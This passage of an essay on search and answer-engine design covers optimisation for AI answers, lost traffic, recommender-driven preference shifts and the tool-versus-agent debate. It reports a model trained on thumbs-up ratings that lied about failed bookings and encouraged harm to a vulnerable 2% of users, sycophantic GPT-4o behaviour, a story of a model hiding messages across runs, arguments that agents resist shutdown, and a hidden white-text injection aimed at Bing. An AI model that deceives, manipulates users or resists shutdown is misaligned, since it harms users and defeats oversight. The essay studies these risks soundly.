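Fortunato and colleagues have the better case on concentration because they compared the prediction with actual visits. Cho and Roy's link counts can't separate the effect of search from the ordinary tendency of well-known pages to attract more links. But a snapshot of visits doesn't show how long a new page waits for its first reader, which is what Cho and Roy modelled. Their worry still seems reasonable for broad queries with thousands of matching pages, but overstated for narrow ones. So a designer should check new pages separately on broad and narrow queries, and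 shouldn't assume that either result still holds when an answer engine reads the pages instead of the searcher.

### Writing to be quoted

With an answer engine, coming first in a list matters less to publishers than getting their words into the answer. Schneier and Donath predicted an industry devoted to this. In an early, harmless case they cite, Mark Riedl, a computer science professor, added a note to his website, in white text on a white background, asking Bing to mention that he was a time travel expert. Visitors couldn't see the note, but Bing's language model processed it and for a while described him that way.

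Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues tested more respectable methods in *GEO* (2023), short for generative engine optimisation. They built a benchmark of 10,000 queries and had a language model answer each one from the top five Google results. They then rewrote sources in various ways and measured how much of the answer came from each source, giving more weight to the answer's earlier words. Adding quotations, statistics or references raised a source's visibility by up to about 40%. Keyword stuffing, an older method, had little or no effect.

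The lower-ranked sites had the most to gain. Adding references raised the visibility of sources in fifth place by 115%, while the top source lost about 30%. That might help a small clinic that never had the money to build links, but it might equally help the brace shop, because the visibility score doesn't depend on whether a statistic is true. A designer should probably expect sites to make up statistics, since that is the easiest way to get more of them.

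Publishers may also rank higher if a language model writes their pages. For *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024), Sunhao Dai and colleagues had language models rewrite human texts without changing their meaning, then ran searches over a mix of both versions. They report that rankers built on neural networks tended to place the machine-written version higher, while older rankers that match words did not. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) also found that rankers based on language models favour machine-written documents, and that copying top-ranked documents makes documents more alike.

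Together, those two findings suggest that the competition could reinforce itself. Machine-written pages would rise in the rankings, other publishers would use machines to imitate them, and the next round would start from a more uniform set of pages. Nobody has measured the whole loop on the live web, but experiments support each step. A designer could test for the first step in an afternoon by giving her ranker two versions of the clinic's page.

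### Fewer clicks, and perhaps fewer pages

A publisher whose words appear in the answer may still lose the reader. The Pew Research Center's study, the source of the 1% figure for clicks inside AI summaries, used the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. The participants made nearly 69,000 Google searches, about 18% of which produced a summary. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to a results page with a summary, and in 15% of visits to a page without one.

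This doesn't prove that the summaries halved the clicks, because nobody assigned summaries to searches at random. Google shows them more often for some kinds of question than others, and some of those questions might have led to few clicks anyway. Google objected that the method was flawed and the queries unrepresentative of its traffic. In August 2025 Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that total clicks from Google to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. She also wrote that more of them were good clicks, from which people didn't quickly return, but she gave no figures for either claim that an outsider could check.

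Both accounts could be true. If summaries caused the whole difference Pew found, 1,000 searches would lead to 150 clicks without summaries and about 137 with summaries on 18% of them. Google's total would then stay level if people searched 9% more, but a publisher would lose about 8% of its clicks if searches on its topic had not grown. If summaries appeared on half of all searches, 1,000 searches would lead to only 115 clicks, and searching would have to grow by 30% to make up for it. Reid herself wrote that some sites were losing traffic while others gained, so the clinic could lose readers to a video even if Google's total stayed level.

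Publishers had few ways to respond. In 2025, a publisher that wanted to keep a passage out of Google's summaries also had to keep it out of the ordinary previews, which would probably lose it even more visitors. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human visits had fallen by roughly 8% in a year, and blamed AI answers and social media. It noticed the fall only after improving its bot detection, because it had been counting bots disguised as people as human visitors.

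Lost visits matter to searchers mainly if people then write less. The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared how activity there changed after ChatGPT's release with the change on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. Beginners and experienced users both posted less, and the drop included good posts as well as poor ones.

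The comparison groups make this much stronger evidence than a before-and-after count. But it concerns a chatbot that replaced a conversation, whereas a clinic writes its page for other reasons, such as finding patients. In *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (2024), Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found a similar drop on Stack Overflow but none in programming groups on Reddit, and suggested that social ties there gave people another reason to take part.

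Writers will respond differently to losing search traffic, depending on why they publish. People who write for companionship may carry on without it, and a business may keep its page up if a few of the remaining visitors become customers. Writers who depend on advertising are more at risk, because they earn nothing from a reader who stays on Google. A search engine's designers could track these groups separately by counting new pages on each topic as well as clicks. If people stop publishing pages about hips, for example, the count will fall even while the engine's answers, drawn from old pages, still look fine.

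## Working out how the people who search will change

Like publishers, who rewrite their pages on purpose, searchers adapt to an engine, though usually without noticing. If people click more this year than last, the engine may have improved, or the people may have become easier to serve. An engine can make people easier to serve quickly by steering them towards easier questions, or more slowly by changing what they want.

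### Why a system rewarded for clicks might change people

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that social media companies have built systems that change people so that they click more. He explained how in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022). The systems that choose what people see on social media are optimised to get as many clicks, or as much of people's time, as possible. They can show people things that already interest them, but Russell says it is more effective to send them a chain of items that gradually makes them more likely to click on whatever comes next. Each item has a tiny effect, but people see hundreds a day.

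A search engine could get more clicks this way, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the woman with the sore knee will search 20 times this month. If the engine shows her pages that suit her, she clicks on the top result 30% of the time, for six clicks. Now suppose it shows her alarming pages about joint damage for the first five searches. She likes these less and clicks only 20% of the time, or once. But they leave her anxious about her health, and anxious people click half the time, so the other 15 searches bring 7.5 clicks, for a total of 8.5.

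If the score covered only the first five searches, the alarming pages would get 1 click and the other pages 1.5. The alarming pages' total is higher from the eighth search. Over 20 searches, they get more clicks overall if they make more than one person in six anxious, even if everyone else keeps clicking at the old rate.

The argument needs three conditions:

1. What the system shows people affects how they behave later.
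2. Their later behaviour counts in the score.
3. Training can find the link between the two.

If the second condition fails, the engine can still make people anxious, but only by accident, because their anxiety doesn't increase its reward. The third condition is the easiest to doubt. Changing somebody takes many steps, and the reward comes late and is hard to separate from the effects of everything else in that person's life, while a page that suits them now gets a click at once. Ordinary training might therefore get nearly all its improvement from better matching pages to people as they already are.

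Russell has suggested that platforms already manipulate people in this way, which goes further than the argument supports. He admitted in the interview that nobody outside the companies can check, because the records are "hidden away in the vaults of the social media companies". He said his claim held "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built".

### Testing the conditions on simulated people

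*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) focuses on the third condition. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if changing users would raise the score, and hidden if the system learns as though the incentive weren't there. They worry that engineers might reveal a hidden incentive by changing the training method, even without changing the measure.

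One of the researchers' tests is a game that a program plays against its past self. In each round it can cooperate, which loses it half a point now and gains it one point in the next round, or defect, which has neither effect. Always cooperating earns half a point more per round than always defecting. But the researchers trained the program to maximise its score in the current round only, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as failing the test, because it is like using five searches to make somebody anxious in order to get the clicks later.

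Programs with simple training almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly alters the new copies' settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each copy still trained only on the current round, but the copies that happened to invest in the future scored better and survived.

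A search company makes a similar selection when it tries several versions of its engine and keeps the one with the best monthly figures. Even if the ranker optimises only for the next click, the company could still end up with a version that changes the people who use it.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much each action is worth, also failed in three of five runs, even without selection among a population of copies. It seldom switched actions, so a round in which it cooperated usually followed another such round and came with the bonus. The method credited that bonus to cooperating in the current round, when it came from cooperating in the previous one.

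The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing readers an article on a topic raised their interest in that topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests more and drove readers away faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left, which made the recommender's task easy. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a weak system may be harmless only because it can't detect the link between changing its readers and improving its accuracy.

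Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, tested the second condition in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Their simulated users started with similar tastes, which drifted to suit what the recommender offered. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

One recommender maximised engagement at the current step. Another used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to maximise it over a whole series of steps. A third did the same but lost points for shifting people's tastes. The researchers added up how much users valued the items they chose, judged by three different sets of tastes:

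| Recommender | Users' tastes at the time | Tastes they started with | Tastes they would have had after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole series | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Whole series, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

An engagement log would contain only the first column of figures, where the second recommender looks best. But its recommendations had no value when judged by the tastes its users started with.

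The recommender that looked only at the current step also changed people, though less, because ignoring later behaviour removes the reward for changing them but doesn't prevent the change. The penalty worked much better. Carroll and colleagues say it led to "slightly lower engagement", but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30%, which a company used to the higher figure might not consider slight.

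Designing a penalty also requires some idea of which changes are bad. Russell rejects the simplest rule, never changing anyone's preferences, because even reading the *Financial Times* changes them and nobody wants to remain a newborn baby. Asking people afterwards whether a change was good doesn't help much, since people who adopt extreme views usually think their old ones were mistaken. Carroll and colleagues used people's reactions to random items as a rough estimate of how their preferences would change without the system's influence. They intended a large departure from this estimate to be a reason to investigate, not proof of harm.

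In both studies, the researchers built the first condition into the simulation. Krueger and colleagues say their readers shift "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting where the recommender would act on its incentive. The studies make Russell's argument more plausible by showing that the three conditions are enough and an ordinary change in training can supply the third. They can't show how often real systems meet all three. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

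### Learning from thumbs-up

Russell's recommender has to change a person over many steps, but an answer engine that learns from people's approval might need only one step, because some people already approve of bad answers.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already had safety training and almost always behaved well at first. The conversations lasted one or two turns and covered therapy, politics, booking trips, and whether to try something risky such as smoking.

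Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, and users tended to give a thumbs-down when told. They couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage users' violence, theft and drug use, because the simulated users rewarded it for that.

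Realistically, not everyone would reward such answers, so the researchers made most of the therapy users sensible and left only 2% who would approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those few from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else proper advice. The descriptions of the 2% hinted that they were gullible, but the result didn't depend on that exact hint.

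A designer who looks at average approval could easily miss that an engine is harming a few of its users. Suppose an engine has 1,000 users, and 980 of them approve of 80% of its answers. The other 20 approve of 30% of honest answers and 90% of harmful ones. If the engine gives everyone honest answers, average approval is 79%. If it gives those 20 people harmful answers instead, the average rises to 80.2%, which looks like a small, welcome improvement.

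Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, with disappointing results. One was to mix in standard safety examples until they made up 75% of the training data. This improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations. The other was to have a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began talking people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Published tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training, and no difference at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

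These were simulated people, and real ones might be harder to please or quicker to complain. The researchers didn't try it on real users, partly for ethical reasons. But a few months later, a company released a model trained partly on real people's approval.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well on the company's standard tests, and people who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Because the company had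 changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

Experiments with real people gave similar results. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real personal conflict with a language model. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated those answers higher and were more willing to use the model again.

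That last finding makes it harder to choose a measure, because a search engine whose results flattered its users would score well even on sessions per user, the measure Microsoft preferred for Bing.

### Evidence from search results

The best-known experiments on search and opinion concern elections. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched the candidates on a mock search engine, and the researchers randomly decided which candidate the top results favoured. They concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, often without people noticing the bias.

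That percentage is the growth in the number of people who preferred the favoured candidate, so if 50 people out of 100 chose her beforehand, a 20% shift means that 60 chose her afterwards. The American participants were judging candidates in an Australian election, and most knew very little about them. The effect was smaller among Indian voters in the middle of a real campaign.

Two years later, Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the experiment and found a 39% shift. When they warned people that the ranking was biased, the shift fell to 22%, or 14% with a more detailed warning. The shift disappeared only when results favouring the two candidates alternated down the page.

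Robertson and his colleagues later recorded the Google results that American volunteers saw around the 2018 and 2020 elections, and the links they followed. In *Users Choose to Engage with More Partisan News than They Are Exposed to on Google Search* (2023), they reported that people chose more news from their own political side, and more from unreliable sources, than Google had shown them. They concluded that users' own choices drove this difference more than Google's ranking did.

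The two results are compatible. The experiments show that a deliberately tilted ranking can move the opinions of readers who know little about the subject, which establishes Russell's first condition, at least over a single session. In the later study, Google's results tilted towards each user's side less strongly than that user's clicks did. If Google's ranking had been optimised for clicks on partisan news, the results should have been moving closer to what people chose.

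This counts against Russell's story for Google Search in those years, though not decisively. If an engine had already spent a decade changing people's tastes, those people would also choose partisan links, and a few months of records wouldn't show whether the engine had shaped their choices. But nobody has shown that this happened, and people get their politics from many places besides a search engine. Rankings seem able to influence people on subjects they know little about, but the evidence that search engines make people more partisan seems weak.

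### When a forecast changes the event

An engine that makes forecasts can change people even if it earns nothing from clicks. This is the central idea of the Predict-O-Matic story, and a small calculation shows how it works.

In the example of the race that sells out because the engine predicts it, suppose the engine now gives the probability of a sell-out. The engineers reward accuracy with the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the engine gave to what happened. The best possible score is 0, and worse forecasts score further below that. If the forecast has no effect on the event, the engine scores best on average by giving the true probability.

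But suppose that the real chance depends on the forecast like this:

chance of selling out = 0.1 + 0.8 × forecast

| Forecast | Real chance of selling out | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −0.69 |
| 90% | 82% | −0.50 |
| 96% | 87% | −0.46 |
| 4% | 13% | −0.46 |

Only the 50% forecast turns out to be correct, but it gets the worst score in the table. The engine scores best by announcing an extreme forecast, because the announcement helps to make the outcome nearly certain, and a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. Forecasts of 4% and 96% work equally well.

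*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients when a program predicts their risk of death to be above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the program predicts more than 70%, these patients get the care, most of them survive, and the prediction looks wrong. The program scores best by predicting exactly 70%, which is not high enough for them to get the care, so most of them die.

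Whether a program would find self-fulfilling forecasts depends again on its training. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a predictor wouldn't normally make them, because it wouldn't treat itself differently from anything else in the world it models. Lukas Finnveden replied that this was probably true if engineers trained the predictor on a fixed set of past events and then froze it, but that training it while its forecasts were affecting events would favour versions whose forecasts helped make themselves come true. The second case includes a search engine that keeps learning from what its users do next.

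In the same discussion, Demski described how this could happen without anybody searching for it. Someone often asks the machine what they are going to do and tends to do whatever it predicts. This makes their behaviour a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and their behaviour becomes more regular still.

One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each choice a person could make. Suppose the woman can follow either of two recovery plans. The first gives her a 50% chance of running the race and the second only 25%. The engine is scored on its forecast for the plan she follows. If it reports both chances correctly, she picks the first plan and its average score is −0.69. If it instead gives the first plan a 20% chance, she picks the second, which halves her chance of running, but the engine's average score rises to −0.56 because the outcome of the worse plan is easier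 to predict. The probabilities come from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved that for a single forecaster no scoring rule of the usual kind, which treats all outcomes alike, can remove this problem.

Hudson proves that two forecasters can solve this problem if each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. Neither forecaster then gains by persuading the woman to choose a more predictable plan, because that plan is easier for both to forecast. She judges each plan by the more favourable of its two forecasts and picks the best one.

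Suppose both forecasters tell the same lie about the first plan. Either could switch to the truth, and the decision-maker would then choose that plan. The honest forecaster would beat the other by 0.22 on average, so the shared lie isn't stable. If one forecaster instead exaggerated the second plan's chances, the other could gain by reporting them honestly. Hudson also proves that only competitive scores of this kind can reward forecasters for honesty with every decision-maker, unless the scoring treats some outcomes as better than others.

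The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities and that each responds as well as possible to the other. It also requires that the forecasts affect events only through the choice, and that the choices be specific enough. If somebody asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order, a forecaster can still influence the order. The rule gives forecasters only a weak reason to be honest about plans that nobody follows.

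Hudson tested the idea in a toy simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Models with ordinary scoring became more accurate about the action taken but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy and results kept improving, even when the two forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same model.

This would suit a search engine's advice to one person better than a public forecast. The woman can choose between two plans, but no single person decides whether the race sells out, because that depends on thousands of runners.

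### Checks a designer can run

The designer can start with the three conditions and a description of the training. She needs to know how far into the future the score covers. She also needs to know how the company picks between versions, because Krueger and colleagues found that selection can reveal an incentive that each version's own training hides. She should repeat the analysis whenever the training changes, even if the measure stays the same.

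Before launch, she could also train a model of users on old logs and use it to simulate how a new version would change them. When Carroll and colleagues tried this on simulated users, their model ranked the recommenders correctly but greatly overrated the worst one, so a bad result from such a model is more informative than a good one. For the version without a penalty, the model estimated the total of the three kinds of value at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. For the version with the penalty, it estimated 15.15, close to the true 15.52.

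After launch, the most useful check is to compare users with a randomly chosen group to whom the system does not adapt. This group could get a plain ranking that ignores their past behaviour, since random results would be useless in a search engine. After three months, the designer gives both groups the plain ranking for a week and compares what they search for. If people with sore knees now look up surgery twice as often in the adapted group as in the other, the engine has probably changed them, because both groups are seeing the same kind of results.

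A difference isn't always bad. The woman may have learned the name of her injury and started typing better queries, which would also make her easier to serve. Someone has to read a sample of the searches to tell whether people are learning or worrying.

The designer can use the same groups to work out where a higher score came from. Suppose 48% of searches succeed in the adapted group and 40% in the other. The designer then gives some of the second group the adapted ranking for a week, and their success rate rises to 42%. Better ranking explains about two points of the eight-point difference, and the other six may come from changes in the users. For a fair comparison, the company should record the second group's searches from the start but not use them until the test, so that the adapted ranking has as much data on that group as on the first.

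The comparison must include people who have stopped using the engine. In the simulated news service, the remaining readers became easier to predict partly because the others had left. A designer who looked only at current users might think people had changed when the engine had merely driven some of them away.

Averages can also hide a small group, such as the 2% in the therapy conversations. The designer could ask independent reviewers to grade a sample of answers without seeing the users' ratings, then read the answers that users rated much higher than the reviewers did. Williams and colleagues warn that the sample has to come from the conversations the system trained on, because general tests may not contain the cues that trigger the bad behaviour. They also found that model judges often missed the subtler cases, so at least some of the reviewers should be people.

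The search engine can forecast every race's chance of selling out but publish only half of the forecasts, chosen at random. If races with a published 90% forecast sell out more often than races with an unpublished 90% forecast, publishing the forecasts is helping to fill the races.

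## Deciding how much the system may do on its own

A published forecast can help to fill a race only because thousands of runners read it and enter, but an agent with access to the entry form could fill the race by itself. Designers therefore have to decide how much the system may do without a person in between, and whether to build a ranker, an answer engine or an agent. Most of the debate about this choice has used the terms "tool" and "agent".

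### Which routes each system leaves open

The thought experiment about perfect search produced six ways to raise the percentage of correct answers. What a system controls determines how many of them it can use.

A ranker controls only the order of the pages. It can improve that order, and it can also change what people want and what publishers write. Those changes are slow because people and publishers have to react to the order on their own. The ranker can't steer people towards easier questions unless engineers also let it control the search suggestions, and it can't act for users, for example by booking a physiotherapist.

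An answer engine also controls the wording, so it can answer an easier question than the one asked, or leave out a disagreement between its sources. In a 2016 forum discussion, one reader imagined how this might get worse without anybody intending it. A company adds a model of each user to predict which answers will disappoint them. The engine then picks a slightly less relevant answer that the user will like more, which sounds like good personalised search. If the company measures satisfaction only by how people feel, a comforting false answer will score higher than an unpleasant true one. If the engine can also predict which answers people will check, it will score best by giving false answers only where nobody will find out, so every answer that users check will be correct.

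An agent can use all six routes. It can collect data, run more searches, and reserve every physiotherapist in town but one.

| System | What it controls | One way to close the extra routes | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker | The order of pages | Stop learning from clicks | Lists that improve with use |
| Answer engine | The wording as well | Allow only quoted passages with links | A single answer put together from several pages |
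| Agent | Actions as well | Ask a person before every action | Most of the time it was supposed to save |

Designers can keep restricting a system until it can do very little. A reader in another forum discussion suggested letting a very powerful machine answer only "yes", "no" or "not sure". That would be safer than letting it write freely, but the woman with the sore knee would probably be told "not sure", which wouldn't help her.

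### The case that a search engine is only a tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. His argument, which a forum reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts with Google Maps. The program scores several routes by things like distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought that almost all software worked this way, and he named Google Search as an example.

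A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would score highest on some parameter, given the data they have. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including other actions that would score well, while the agent carries out the best action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can use it to build either system. Karnofsky argued that nothing in the tool version instructs the program to maximise anything in the world. It may misinterpret a question and put the wrong answer first, but it has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

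He had also thought about how a tool would get more data. It would treat its existing data as fixed, and if more would help, it would explain what it proposed to collect and why. Once particular kinds of request had gone well for a while, people could let the tool carry them out without review.

A commenter in the 2016 discussion argued that Google Search won't kill people to use their atoms for better results, because it runs a fixed process that usually produces good results and doesn't pursue them as a goal. The commenter added that a tool is safer if people understand its process and can predict the consequences.

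This describes a ranker with fixed weights very well, but it is less accurate for a company that repeatedly changes the weights and keeps whichever version scores best. Each version still runs a fixed process, but the company chose that process for its score, and Krueger and colleagues' experiments showed that such selection can favour versions that change their users.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler developed the tool idea into a model of a whole industry. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each performing a task. Agents are one kind of product in this model, and people can make progress without them. A search company already looks a little like this, with separate programs for crawling, spelling and ranking.

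Drexler's most useful claim for search is that designers can optimise advice without optimising it to make people accept it. Suppose that 90% of people with the woman's injury recover in time for the race if they rest, and nobody recovers in time otherwise. Plain advice to rest persuades 40% of people, while a frightening answer about surgery persuades 70%. If the measure counts recoveries among everyone who asked, the plain answer scores 36% and the frightening one 63%. If it counts recoveries only among people who took the advice, both score 90%, so frightening people doesn't raise the score.

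The second measure removes the reward for manipulation, but it leaves out 27 extra recoveries per 100 people, which a doctor might think worth a little alarm. The measure also needs some correction, because people who follow plain advice may be more careful in other ways. Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems with "perversely appealing messages", and he lists seductive and addictive applications among the remaining risks. Much of the evidence on how searchers change concerns those risks.

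### The explanation is an output too

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He granted that a tool might be the best design but denied that it was a simple one. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that ended with an instruction to report the best action. Yudkowsky thought this instruction hid much of the difficulty. The full explanation for a chess computer's recommended move, for example, is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which nobody can check.

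The designers might then require explanations that people can understand, but the program would need some score to choose between possible explanations. One of the forum's readers described what could happen if the score rewarded accurate predictions. A man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program tells him he will almost certainly die of it soon, he despairs and takes his own life, and the disease is gone at no cost. Scoring explanations by whether they lead to a good outcome would favour useful lies, and scoring them by the user's happiness would again favour comfortable falsehoods.

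*What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a post in the same debate, objected that the machine in this story is still an agent. A tool would choose its answer separately from deciding how to present it, so the presentation wouldn't be aimed at making the answer come true. That seems right, and an answer engine can keep the two steps separate by finding its evidence before it writes. But training on thumbs-up ratings links them again, because people rate the finished answer. The post also acknowledged that as its definition of a tool became more precise, it became less certain that nearly all powerful systems would be tools.

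Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Many programs act without a person's approval, as when a computer moves data around in its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix, but people mostly notice the programs that consult them.

*Search Is All You Need*, a short story by a forum user called blake8086, tries to show that even a program with no memory and no clock can affect the world. The program only completes text. When asked for the best response to COVID-19, it infers that it is probably run repeatedly, and it ends its answer with slightly odd wording. When somebody feeds that answer back in, the next run recognises the wording as a message from an earlier one. This lets the program plan across runs, and it ends the pandemic in a way that people wouldn't have wanted.

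Readers objected that a program trained to complete text has no such plan. One pointed out that if training gave it a mistaken goal, the goal would probably still be about text. Another thought nobody understood these systems well enough to be sure, but saw only about a 5% chance that even a distant successor would be a powerful agent with goals about the real world. The author admitted cheating a little to finish the story quickly.

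The story's general claim doesn't depend on its plot, because text affects the world whenever people act on it. The writer Gwern Branwen points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that so many drivers follow directions from Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example of a tool, that they change the traffic, and that finding each driver the best route can make everyone slower. Mathematicians call this Braess's paradox.

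Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town every morning by one of two routes. Each route combines a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, with a narrow road, which takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the map adds a shortcut that joins the two narrow roads and takes no time at all. Driving on both narrow roads is now always quicker than using a wide one, so everybody does it, and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody can save time by going back to a wide road, because that trip would take 85 minutes.

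Every driver has the fastest route available, given what the others are doing, so the map gets a perfect score on a measure that checks this for each driver. Yet everyone arrives 15 minutes later than before. This suggests that a tool can do harm without making a mistake, even if, like the map, it has no plan and takes no action.

### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern's main argument is that systems built only to give advice will come to act on their own, because people want results more than advice. A traveller, for example, wants to be at the destination, and directions are a poor substitute. Waiting for a person's approval also slows the system down. If a human takes up half the time in a process, making the program infinitely fast can at most double the overall speed.

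People also get worse at supervising. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the programs suggested moves and the people chose between them. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern adds that agents should be better even at answering questions, because an agent can decide which pages to read next, when to think for longer and when to stop. It can also choose only to talk, as a tool does, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps. But designers have to choose between existing systems, and a good ranker may well beat a mediocre agent. A lot of a system's ability may also come from training a language model on a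 fixed collection of text, with only a small component added to take actions.

*Tools want to become agents* gives a shorter argument. When somebody asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they have, the tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be one that the tool carries out. A person still has to agree, but the woman who asks how to find a physiotherapist this week will probably accept if the tool offers to ring round the clinics for her.

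*Aren't AIs just tools?* says that companies are making AI more agentic because it makes business sense. This is plainly true, since they now sell agents. It also says that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whatever the engineers want. This second claim needs outside evidence, because it comes from If Anyone Builds It, a campaign website that argues AI may destroy humanity.

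The market has mostly favoured agents over tools, as Gwern predicted. Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, which looks less likely now than it did in 2012. His advice to prefer a tool where one is enough could still be sound.

### Why many goals make the same things useful

An agent with a harmless goal may still cause harm. Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued that a machine whose goal is good chess should try to stay on because it can't play chess when it is off. Omohundro (2013) suggested in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* that the robot could also benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess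 books and tutors.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which combines two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have counting grains of sand as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would help with so many goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples include staying in operation and keeping the same goals. An agent whose goals change won't finish pursuing its current ones. He disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because people can do something for its consequences, such as filling in a tax return to avoid a penalty, without having a drive to do it.

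A search agent that maximises correct answers could give more of them if it had more data about the woman, more computers, and a guarantee that the company won't replace it next month. These would be useful to it even if it had no fear and didn't care about power for its own sake.

For the argument to hold, the goal must extend some way into the future, and the agent must be able to predict how being turned off would affect its score and have some way to prevent the shutdown. The attempt must also be worth making. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow concentrates on this last condition in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't going to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of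 milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources on the way.

Gallow tested the thesis by supposing that an agent's desires were picked at random from all possible desires, and asking which choices the agent would favour. He found a tendency to leave less to chance, to keep the same desires, and to make choices that leave more options open later. He didn't find a general tendency towards survival or acquiring resources.

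Random desires are a poor model of a search agent, as Gallow more or less concedes, because engineers optimise the agent for one measure. Whether it would gain from disabling its off switch depends heavily on which measure they choose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that disabling the switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the whole job. If the job is to book one appointment, which takes a minute, the chance that somebody turns the agent off in that minute might be 1 in 100,000. Disabling the switch would then do about a hundred times more harm to the agent's score than good. But if the job is to answer as many questions as possible over ten years, and there is an even chance that the company will replace the agent, on average halfway through, its expected score would fall by a quarter. Disabling the switch would then prevent a loss 250 times greater than the one it risks.

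Drexler's claim that services can run on bounded goals applies well to a search engine. A designer can ask for the best answer to one query within a set time and amount of computing. This removes most of the reason for the system to pursue anything beyond that answer, but the company may reintroduce a long-term goal if it selects versions of the system by their yearly figures.

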